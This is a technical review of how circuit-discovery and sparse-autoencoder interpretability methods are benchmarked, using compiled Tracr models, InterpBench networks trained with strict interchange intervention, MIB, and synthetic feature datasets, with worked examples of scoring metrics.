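The program determines the compiled model's correct circuit. The first MLP computes `is_x` from the token's identity. The second head takes its values from that MLP and its queries and keys from the input, and it sends `frac_prevs` to the output. A circuit-finding tool should report these connections and no others.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested their tool, ACDC, on this model and a compiled program that reverses lists. They treated a head's queries, keys and values as separate parts, which gives true circuits of 10 and 15 connections. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. It replaces what each connection carries and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. They compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns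 what components it can switch off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which estimates importance from gradients.

They varied each tool's threshold or its equivalent, and measured how many true and false connections the tool kept. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a tool that finds every true connection before it includes a false one. They ran each tool once with replacement activations from another input and once with zeros:

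| Tool | Fraction of "x", other input | Reverse, other input | Fraction of "x", zeros | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.193 | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

ACDC went from poor to perfect on the same two networks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the difference to the answer key. In the `frac_prevs` model, the head uses its direct connection to the input only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's activations with those from another input changes nothing, and ACDC correctly removes the connection. Replacing them with zeros erases the positions. In the worked example, every score would then be 0, the head would average over all five tokens, and the output would be 2/5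 everywhere. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is right when the replacement is zeros but wrong when it is activations from another input.

When Miller and colleagues used the answer key that matches activations from another input, all three tools scored perfectly on both programs. The new key doesn't account for all of the improvement, because they also changed SP and HISP to rate connections instead of whole components. Their explanation of ACDC's low scores may also be incomplete. Conmy and colleagues report scrambling the position encodings in the replacement inputs so that parts of the circuit that depend only on position would show up. If the low-scoring runs included this step, the position connection can't fully explain the low scores.

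Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit is undefined until someone chooses how to ablate the rest of the network, because that choice determines whether working out the positions is part of the task. This result is stronger than Méloux and colleagues' finding that trained networks contain many circuits, because every weight in the compiled transformer has a known purpose and two answers are still defensible.

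These two programs have also become too easy to be useful for ranking good tools. The method in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to learn an on-off switch for every connection, and it recovers both circuits perfectly. The three older tools do too, once the key matches. The tools do differ in GPT-2 on a varied version of the task of picking out the right person's name, where Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method's circuit with 2.65 times fewer connections.

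Some tests check whether a method can recover individual neurons, not only whole heads and MLPs. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports such a test on four compiled programs that work on sequences of four tokens, with residual streams of 15 to 74 dimensions. The method recovered every neuron for the programs that copy, reverse and swap. The fourth program, "echo", got only 42% of its answers right once compiled, and the recovered circuit reproduced that behaviour, including the errors. That is the correct result, but the program's stated purpose can't serve as ground truth unless someone checks that the compiled model fulfils it.

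### Recognising the same program in two networks

RASP also makes it easy to write several programs for one task, which is useful for testing tools that compare mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. Their test task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two count to find duplicates. They then produced 100 variants of each program's transformer, trained to keep the same algorithm with different weights and architectures. All 600 models are at least 96% accurate, so it is hard to distinguish them by their answers alone.

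To compare networks A and B, Sun and Toneva take a variant of A and check whether A's internal activations are more similar to the variant's than to B's. If B uses the same algorithm, it is in effect one more variant, and the answer should be yes about half the time. They repeat this with many variants and with the roles of A and B reversed. If p is the overall share of yes answers, the score is

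congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when A and B are always closer to their own variants. Congruity was high between models of the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity, which a plain verdict of "same" or "different" would miss. The test does assume that training the variants left the algorithm intact.

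### Forcing a compiled model into superposition

Giving each variable its own dimensions makes a compiled model easy to read, perhaps too easy. A tool that inspects one entry of the residual stream at a time would find every variable, but would fail on a network that stores features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the stream, which would mix the variables across all entries without changing what the model computes. They also tried a more thorough remedy, compressing the stream into fewer dimensions.

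A compiled model can be compressed by freezing its weights and training a single matrix W with D rows and d columns, where D is the original number of dimensions and d is a smaller number. Each block writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through the transpose, Wᵀ. Training penalises errors in the final output and differences between the compressed and original models in each layer's output. The matrix WWᵀ shows how strongly each original variable appears when a block reads another.

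The `frac_prevs` model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions to see what W had learned. The input marker for "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions. The markers for the other letters, which the program never needs, had disappeared. The position markers overlapped, as expected for features that are never active at the same time. The marker for "x" and `is_x` also shared some space, probably because they carry the same information. Earlier studies of superposition used toy networks whose features do not depend on each other in this way. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not separate useful variables from useless ones.

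Compression was less faithful for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. Lindner and colleagues traced this to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled model stores it as a categorical variable, while the compressed model appeared to store it as a single number. Training had changed the mechanism even though it could adjust only one matrix and the loss penalised differences at every layer, so the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly. Compression makes a compiled model more realistic, but researchers then have to check whether it still follows the program.

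### A larger set of programs

Two or four programs are a narrow basis for judging a tool, and RASP programs take time to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, had a language model write them. They chose 121 simple algorithms that turn one sequence into another and asked a version of GPT-4 for a program for each. A program had to pass five checks:

1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right output on 1,000 test inputs, according to a separate Python function written by hand.
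3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which rejects some programs that would not translate into equivalent weights.
4. It compiles without errors such as a division by zero.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right output on the same 1,000 inputs.

The last check would have caught the "echo" program. Thurnherr and Scheurer also inspected the programs, found that only 49 of the 121 were correct, and wrote the other 72 by hand.

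Thurnherr and Scheurer then used 20 of the finished programs as examples in the prompt and tested language models on the remaining 101. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 57 with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the algorithms were not the obstacle. It succeeded mostly on short programs. When they weighted each task by the number of RASP functions in its program, its score fell from 0.56 to 0.29. These models were from 2024, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected later ones to do better.

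Most TracrBench programs are small, with 3 to 10 RASP functions, although the longest has 43 and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million weights. Besides being smaller than ordinary models, the compiled models have weights that are mostly zeros, in a pattern that training is unlikely to produce. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore recommend the collection for testing tools but not for developing them, since a developer could end up with a tool that works only on such weights.

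*TracrBench* argues that a tool able to interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on its benchmark would count clearly against a tool. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, treating compiled models as a minimum bar but adding that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have. ACDC's poor result supports their caution, since at least part of it came from the answer key. Failure on a compiled model is a good reason to look for a fault in the tool, but the fault may be in the test. A pass may not carry over to trained models either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes this concern about results on synthetic models, though it counts Tracr among the field's standard benchmarks.

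Some researchers now use TracrBench as a source of programs and train new weights for them. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) needed many networks with known circuits to train a single model that predicts the circuits of unseen networks. They started from InterpBench, a collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits, and tried to add 30 TracrBench programs using the same kind of training, but only eight passed their check. Their predictor reached a median AUC of 0.946 on 16 held-out networks.

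### Programs that RASP cannot express

Writing more RASP programs would not remove the limits of the language itself. A RASP program gives a definite output for each position, while a language model gives probabilities for the next token. Many of the circuits found in language models work by making certain tokens more or less likely, which Lindner and colleagues note RASP cannot express. RASP also lacks open-ended loops, so it cannot express algorithms whose number of steps isn't fixed in advance.

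Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) remove the second limit in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. Each rule in their language, PSL, pairs a condition with an action, such as "if this variable has this value, write that value into another variable". One compiler turns the rules into instructions about queries, keys and values, and another turns those instructions into weights. They prove that PSL is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation a computer can carry out in principle.

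Smolensky and colleagues use PSL for tasks in which a network has to pick up a pattern from a single demonstration in its prompt. In one example, the prompt shows a passive sentence rewritten as a logical formula, followed by a new passive sentence that the network has to rewrite in the same way. The compiled network can also follow such patterns in meaningless symbols, so it cannot be relying on knowledge of English. Tracr's output is an ordinary transformer apart from the missing layer normalisation, but PSL compiles to a modified transformer that uses only discrete attention. Smolensky and colleagues built it to show how a transformer could manipulate symbols, and anyone who wanted to test interpretability methods on it would first have to adapt tools designed for ordinary transformers.

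## Training a transformer to follow a chosen circuit

A builder who wants a transformer with both natural weights and a known circuit can choose the circuit first and then train a network to implement it. Ordinary training would leave the circuit unknown, and compiling the circuit into a transformer would produce unnatural weights. During training, interchange interventions can measure how far the network is from the chosen circuit by replacing a component's activation with the one from another input. If the component holds a certain variable, this replacement should affect the output exactly as changing the variable would.

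### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Their goal was to help networks handle unfamiliar combinations of inputs better by giving them an internal structure that fits the task, not to test interpretability tools. IIT worked better than two simpler ways of using knowledge of that structure in training.

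IIT starts from a causal model, which here means a small program with named intermediate variables. The user also chooses a map Π from each variable V to the network components that should hold it. Training uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. Let H be the causal model and N the network, and let V ← s mean "give V the value it has on input s". The loss is

L_IIT = Σ Loss( H(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) ),

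summed over pairs of inputs, where Loss is an ordinary measure of error. The causal model's output after a swap serves as the correct answer for the network after the matching swap. A loss of zero on all pairs means that every such swap has the same effect in both, which makes the causal model a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes x AND y:

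h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y

h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The network's answer is yes when its output is positive, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The causal model has one variable for each input, and the map assigns these variables to h₁ and h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping in the first variable from the source makes both variables 1 in the causal model, so the answer should be yes. The same swap on h₁ in the network gives 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so the network's answer is no. Ordinary training would never correct this mistake, because no input produces this pair of hidden values.

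With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 possible swaps, and six of them give the wrong answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the right answer, here 81.25%. One training update on the failed swap raises the weight from x to h₁ to 0.5012 and the weight from y to h₂ to 0.5512, and slightly changes the output weights and the constant. All 32 swaps then give the right answer.

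### The strict version

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, wanted networks for testing circuit tools. IIT falls short for this purpose because it swaps only the components that the map assigns to a variable and never checks the others. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in a single component and has two spare ones. The chosen component outputs 3x + 2, the spare ones output x and −x, and the network adds all three, so its answer is always right. Replacing the chosen component's output with its output on another input, s, gives 3s + 2, as it should, because the spare ones still cancel. The IIT loss is therefore zero, yet swapping one spare component alone changes the answer, so a circuit tool would have good reason to report that component.

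Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. If U is a component outside the circuit and y_b is the correct output for the base, the penalty is

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, N(b; U ← s) ).

A third term, L_behaviour = Σ Loss( y_b, N(b) ), keeps the network accurate when nothing is swapped.

One of the programs in InterpBench is `frac_prevs`, which gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled transformer serves as the causal model. Its first MLP computes `is_x`, and a head in the second layer averages the result. Take "xacx" as the base and "acxx" as the source. A training step then has three parts:

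1. Pick a variable, such as `is_x`. Giving the compiled model the source's values, 0, 0, 1, 1, changes its output to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. Copy the first MLP's activations from the source run to the base run in the new network, and adjust the weights to bring its output closer to these numbers. If the second-layer head had learned to read the letters directly from the input, the output would stay near the base's answer and the error would be large.
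2. Pick a component outside the circuit, such as a spare head, and copy its activations in the same way. The target is now the base's own answer, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Adjust the weights again.
3. Run the network on the base without a swap, with the same target, and adjust the weights once more.

Gupta and colleagues gave the first and third terms a weight of 1 and chose the strict term's weight separately for each program, ranging from 0.4 to 10, the weight for `frac_prevs`. They trained their main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right answer for every validation pair they checked.

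They later revised the recipe to add the three losses together and make one weight update from the sum, which made training more stable. The new version also swaps each component outside the circuit with probability one half, so that several change at once. When only one changes at a time, the others can learn to compensate for it.

### The networks in InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 networks. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them from compiled programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The trained networks have room for heads outside the circuit because they have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. Training each network usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

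The remaining network performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence with the right person's name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary". Other researchers had found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small by hand, and Gupta and colleagues wrote a simplified version of it. One step finds the repeated name, another passes it on as the name to suppress, and the last raises the scores of all the other names. Each step occupies a whole layer of a six-layer network.

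A network trained to follow a chosen circuit separates the circuit's components from the rest more clearly than GPT-2 small does. When Gupta and colleagues swapped one component of GPT-2 small at a time, the answer changed in 2.8% of cases on average for components in the hand-found circuit and 0.9% for those outside it. Some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones, so the hand-found circuit is a poor standard for testing interpretability methods. In the trained network, the answer changed in at least 48% of cases for every component in the circuit and at most 0.1% for the rest.

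In the 16 compiled programs that Gupta and colleagues evaluated in detail, no component outside the circuit changed more than 9% of answers when its activations were replaced, and most changed none. Networks trained with plain IIT failed this check. However, SIIT trains networks to pass this kind of test, so other ways of replacing activations are more informative. Replacing a component's activations with their average made little difference to the results, but replacing them with zeros (zero ablation) had a larger effect. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the answers. One reason may be that the strict loss lets an outside component add a constant amount to the output, which zeros would remove. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that zero ablation is widely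 considered unreliable.

They also replaced all the outside components at once with their averages. If the circuit alone produced the answers, accuracy should have stayed near 100%, but the median was about 86%. For `frac_prevs`, accuracy fell to zero when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the right one. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1, only 84% passed. Gupta and colleagues point out that changing so many activations can push any network into unusual states. But the original recipe swapped outside components one at a time, so it did little to stop them from contributing together. The answer key is therefore more reliable for tools that test one component at a time than for tools that remove most of the network.

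Gupta and colleagues checked in two ways whether the networks resemble normally trained ones. They compared the distribution of weights in one MLP of the `frac_prevs` network with that of a network trained normally on the same program. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model. They also ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured each network's accuracy after removing the parts ACDC excluded. Across five programs, these accuracies correlated with those of normally trained networks at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. By both measures, the networks are clearly closer to normally trained ones than compiled models are, but the normally trained networks were small and each learned a single toy program. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because networks that perform only one task have too few features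 to show superposition.

### Scoring a circuit edge by edge

A known circuit provides a list of the connections, or edges, that a tool should find. Most circuit tools give every edge a score, and the tester keeps those above some cut-off. Suppose a network has ten edges, three of them in the true circuit, and a tool ranks them from most to least important as follows:

true, false, true, false, false, true, false, false, false, false

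| Edges kept | True edges kept | False edges kept | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3/10 | 1 | 1 |

The false positive rate is the share of false edges that the tool keeps. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every cut-off gives the ROC curve, and the area under this curve (AUC) summarises the ranking. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Here, the three true edges rank above 7, 6 and 4 of the seven false ones, so the AUC is 17/21, or 0.81. Random rankings would average 0.5.

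The AUC can be high when true edges are rare, even if many of the top-ranked edges are wrong. If the network had another 90 false edges and the tool ranked them all last, the AUC would rise to 0.99, but one of the top three edges would still be wrong. Tan and colleagues tested their predictor on networks whose median circuit contains 5.7% of the edges. Its median AUC was 0.946, but when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall was 0.46.

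The AUC also depends on how many cut-offs the tester uses to draw the curve. With cut-offs at only 1, 2, 5 and 10 edges, and straight lines between the points, the ranking above has an AUC of 0.67 instead of 0.81.

SIIT determines which head holds a variable, but not whether that head uses its queries, keys or values to compute it. In InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues therefore count a connection to a head as found if the tool selects any of the three.

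### How the tools ranked

Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC and two forms of Subnetwork Probing (SP): the original, which learns switches for components, and a version that learns switches for edges. They also included edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of replacing every edge at once:

estimated effect = (activation on the other input − activation on this input) · gradient.

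This is accurate only if the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which helps when the relationship is curved.

On the 16 main networks, ACDC scored significantly higher than EAP and both forms of SP, but its difference from EAP-IG was not significant. An ACDC score picked at random from the 16 would beat a random EAP score 91% of the time, a component-level SP score 74% of the time, and an edge-level SP score only 54% of the time. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not shown a difference between ACDC and component-level SP.

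Some of ACDC's lead may come from how the networks were trained. SP and EAP rely on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. However, EAP-IG also relies on gradients, and it did well.

### Known circuits beside natural models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes one network of this kind alongside four ordinary language models, which range from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues trained the network to follow a circuit for IOI, and they use AUC to score tools on it.

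For the ordinary models, they measure faithfulness, f, at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If C_k is the circuit a tool picks when it may keep a fraction k of the edges, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards finding components that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any difference from the full network, so lower is better. A tool that leaves out harmful components might find circuits with a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size. Its CPR would be an excellent 1.2, but its CMD would be 0.2 because the circuits behave differently from the full network.

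Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, and methods that learn switches, such as SP, performed best. This broadly fits the InterpBench results, where EAP-IG and edge-level SP came close to ACDC. But one network with a known circuit, on one task, is too little evidence to show whether ranking tools by faithfulness generally gives the same order as ranking them by how well they recover known circuits.

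Tan and colleagues ran a better test, because they computed both kinds of score on the same 16 networks with known circuits, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table gives medians for AUC, precision and recall, and the mean for CMD. Precision and recall are for circuits no larger than the true one.

| Tool | AUC | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
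| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| SP, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| SP, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

ACDC and EAP-IG do well on every measure, but the ranking of EAP and edge-level SP depends on the measure. EAP is better at finding the true edges, but its CMD is more than three times as high as SP's, so a leaderboard based on CMD would rank SP above it. SP's switches are trained to preserve the network's behaviour, which is close to what CMD measures, and Tan and colleagues note that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the right edges. The same doubt applies to progress on MIB's leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several tools and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well, but the competition scored circuits by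 faithfulness, so these gains may not all be gains in finding the right edges.

The rankings by AUC are not entirely stable either. The AUC values in the table use all the cut-offs available for each tool. With MIB's ten circuit sizes instead, EAP-IG had the highest median, and ACDC fell below both of the new methods that Tan and colleagues proposed. EAP also did much better here than in the original InterpBench comparison, perhaps partly because Tan and colleagues used validation data to decide, for each tool, whether to rank edges by raw or absolute scores.

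MIB's other track does the reverse of IIT. It starts with a trained network, and the tool has to find where the network holds a variable from a given causal model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The tester swaps what the tool found and checks whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions from examples of such swaps, did best. SAE features were no better than single neurons. In the 2025 competition, methods that could learn nonlinear features improved substantially on earlier results. These scores measure how well a variable describes the network's responses to swaps, but for an ordinary model nobody knows whether the network uses that variable.

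### The cost of more known circuits

SIIT failed on most of the 30 TracrBench programs that Tan and colleagues tried to add to InterpBench. One program did not compile within the time limit, and another 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, leaving only eight usable.

InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues count 84 networks trained from compiled programs and two versions of IOI. They excluded 48 of the 84 because each had the same circuit, at the level of heads and MLPs, as one of eight others. Many of the programs just apply a single function, such as squaring or cosine, to each number in a list, so their circuits differ little. One released network was defective. After adding their eight networks and removing networks closely related to the test cases, Tan and colleagues had 41 networks in 23 groups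 of related programs.

The eight remaining programs are probably not representative of the 30 candidates. Five of them belong to a group in which no circuit has more than three edges, while the median circuit in the test set has 18 and the largest has 66. This suggests that programs with simple circuits are more likely to pass, although confirming it would require comparing their circuits with those of the 22 rejected programs. InterpBench was filtered in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until all the swaps in the validation set succeeded, so a program that SIIT could not fit would not have produced a network that met this standard.

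However, some of the 21 failed networks might train successfully with a different random seed or a different weight on the strict loss. Gupta and colleagues found that both affect the outcome of training, much more for some programs than for others. Trying more seeds and weights would require more training runs per network.

If the easy programs survive, the absolute scores of circuit tools on these networks are probably too high. The ranking could be biased too, because SIIT favours circuits whose components respond strongly to swaps, and ACDC finds components by measuring that response. As a partial check, one could rank the tools separately on the small and large circuits in Tan and colleagues' test set, which have between 2 and 66 edges, and see whether the order changes.

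## Planting known features in artificial activations

InterpBench's single-task networks are not useful for testing SAEs, and most synthetic tests of SAEs use no network. Researchers instead choose a set of feature directions, combine them into artificial activations, train an SAE on those activations, and compare its dictionary with the original directions. This gives complete ground truth about the features but none about mechanism, because no network uses the features to compute an answer.

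### Three features in two dimensions

The builder draws N random directions, d₁ to d_N, in a space of D dimensions, with N larger than D. To make one sample, the builder picks which features are on, picks a strength for each of them, and adds everything up:

h = s₁c₁d₁ + s₂c₂d₂ + … + s_N c_N d_N + b.

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is on and 0 if it is off, cᵢ is its strength, and b is a constant offset that many builders leave out. The SAE receives only the sums.

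The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If features 1 and 2 are on with strengths 2 and 1, the sample is h = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). Someone who knows the directions can recover the strengths from this sample by assuming that no strength is negative and that few features are on. Both assumptions are needed because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the sample unchanged. For example, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 give the same sample as 2, 1 and 0. Of the combinations without negative strengths, only 2, 1 and 0 leaves a feature off.

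The task is harder for an SAE's encoder, because it reads each feature with a single weighted sum of the numbers in h, followed by a cut-off such as ReLU. Using the directions themselves as weights gives readings of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Feature 2 is on but reads as zero, because feature 1 contributes 2·cos 120° = −1 and cancels it. Other weights don't solve the problem, because an exact reading of feature 2 has to ignore both feature 1 and feature 3. Its weights must therefore be at right angles to both d₁ and d₃, and the only such vector in a plane is (0, 0).

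O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved in general that an encoder of this form cannot recover every sparse combination, even when recovery is possible in principle. They also compared SAEs with sparse coding, an older method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each sample. With 16 features in 8 dimensions and three on at a time, sparse coding matched the true feature strengths more than 10% better than the SAEs and learned a better dictionary.

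The SAE has to learn the directions too. If only one feature is on at a time, all samples lie on three rays, and the directions are easy to find. Samples with two features on fall between the rays and make the directions harder to find. Suppose features 1 and 2 always occur together, in the ratio 2 to 1. A single dictionary entry pointing at 30 degrees, with strength 1.73, then exactly rebuilds a sample whose features have strengths 2 and 1. Training favors merging the two features because the sparsity penalty is then proportional to 1.73 instead of 3.

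Learning the directions seems to be the bigger obstacle. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder of trained SAEs with a separate optimisation for each sample. With the true directions, this method recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from training. With the directions the SAE had learned, the poor results hardly improved, because many of those directions were substantially wrong.

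### Scoring recovery

The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance,

1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (variance of h),

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. It requires no ground truth. Recovery scores do, and most of them start from the cosine similarity between dictionary entries and true directions.

Suppose an SAE trained on the small example ends up with entries at 0, 110 and 130 degrees. Two of them crowd around feature 2, and none points towards feature 3. Ignoring signs, the cosines are:

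| | Entry at 0° | Entry at 110° | Entry at 130° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (0°) | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Feature 2 (120°) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Feature 3 (240°) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

Matching each entry to its closest feature gives an average cosine of 0.99, which hides the missing feature. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) instead pairs every entry with a different feature, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the highest total. Here the entry at 130 degrees is paired with feature 2 and the entry at 110 degrees with feature 3, so the MCC is (1.00 + 0.98 + 0.64)/3, or about 0.88. This score is still inflated, because two random directions in a plane have an average absolute cosine of 0.64. In 768 dimensions that average is about 0.03, so a high MCC is unlikely to occur by chance.

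A second score checks whether an entry is active on the right samples. Suppose an entry is active on 100 samples and its feature on 80, with 60 in common. Its precision is 60/100, its recall is 60/80, and its F1 is 2/3. The tester averages F1 over all entries. But each entry is usually scored against its best-matching feature, so two entries that track the same feature can both score well. It therefore helps to count how many different features were matched.

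### What makes the task harder

Early tests had few features, and each team built its own test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard version with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Its generator has settings for most of the known difficulties.

Crowding can be measured by taking each feature's cosine similarity with the feature that overlaps it most, then averaging over all features. This average is about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench. It falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of dimensions and rises very slowly with the number of features, so adding dimensions reduces crowding much faster than removing features does.

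A feature that is rarely on adds little to the total reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn it. In SynthSAEBench, the most common features are on in up to 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. Average strengths range from 5 down to 4. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let the strengths vary more from sample to sample, MCC went up and F1 went down. Strong activations make a feature's direction easier to find, but the SAE cannot distinguish weak ones from the overlap of other features.

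To correlate features, the generator draws correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should be on 2.5% of the time has a threshold of 1.96. Stronger correlation raised explained variance for nearly all SAEs but slightly lowered F1. This fits the idea that SAEs reconstruct activations more efficiently by mixing correlated features in one entry.

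Hierarchy is an extreme form of correlation. "Golden retriever" implies "dog", and "dog" implies "animal". SynthSAEBench has 128 trees in which each feature has four children, down to a depth of three, which gives 128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880 features. A child can be on only if its parent is, at most one of the four siblings is on at a time, and a child's activation is stronger when its parent's is. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. As with the merged entry at 30 degrees, an SAE can keep fewer entries active by learning one for "animal and dog" and another for "animal but not dog". This failure is called feature absorption.

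The standard version leaves one known difficulty almost entirely out. Its offset b has length 0.5, while a typical activation has length 28. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied much larger offsets. An encoder direction that points away from a large offset gets a negative reading on every input, so its entry never fires and never learns. If γ is the length of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it, the share of entries that are dead in this way before training starts is about

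Φ(−4.26/γ)

over 100,000 samples, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula closely matched their synthetic activations. It gives practically zero for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly what they measured in the protein model AlphaFold3. Subtracting the average activation first solves the problem.

All these settings assume that a feature is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a generator that instead plants features as shapes, 48 in all, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips.

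### Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit

SAEs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active entries:

| Type | How it limits active entries |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the entries |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest entries for each input |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest entries in a batch, k per input on average |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each entry |
| Matryoshka | Here, like BatchTopK, but the first 128, 512 and 2,048 entries must also reconstruct the input on their own |
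| Matching Pursuit | Picks k entries one after another, subtracting each one's contribution before the next pick |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained every SAE type except plain TopK on 200 million samples, with an average of 15 to 45 active entries. The SAEs had 4,096 entries, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to capture everything the model represents. MCC averages over the 4,096 pairs, so the features an SAE has no room for do not lower its score.

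Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU ranked in the middle, close to each other. For all types, more active entries raised recall and lowered precision. SAEs for language models show the same patterns, which is some evidence that the generator is realistic in the ways that affect the ranking. Supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to separate out.

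Matryoshka SAEs suit trees because their first entries have to learn general concepts, so they may have benefited from the fact that two thirds of the features belong to trees. The ranking held when the correlations, the firing frequencies and the depth of the trees were changed, but a version with no trees would be a more direct check.

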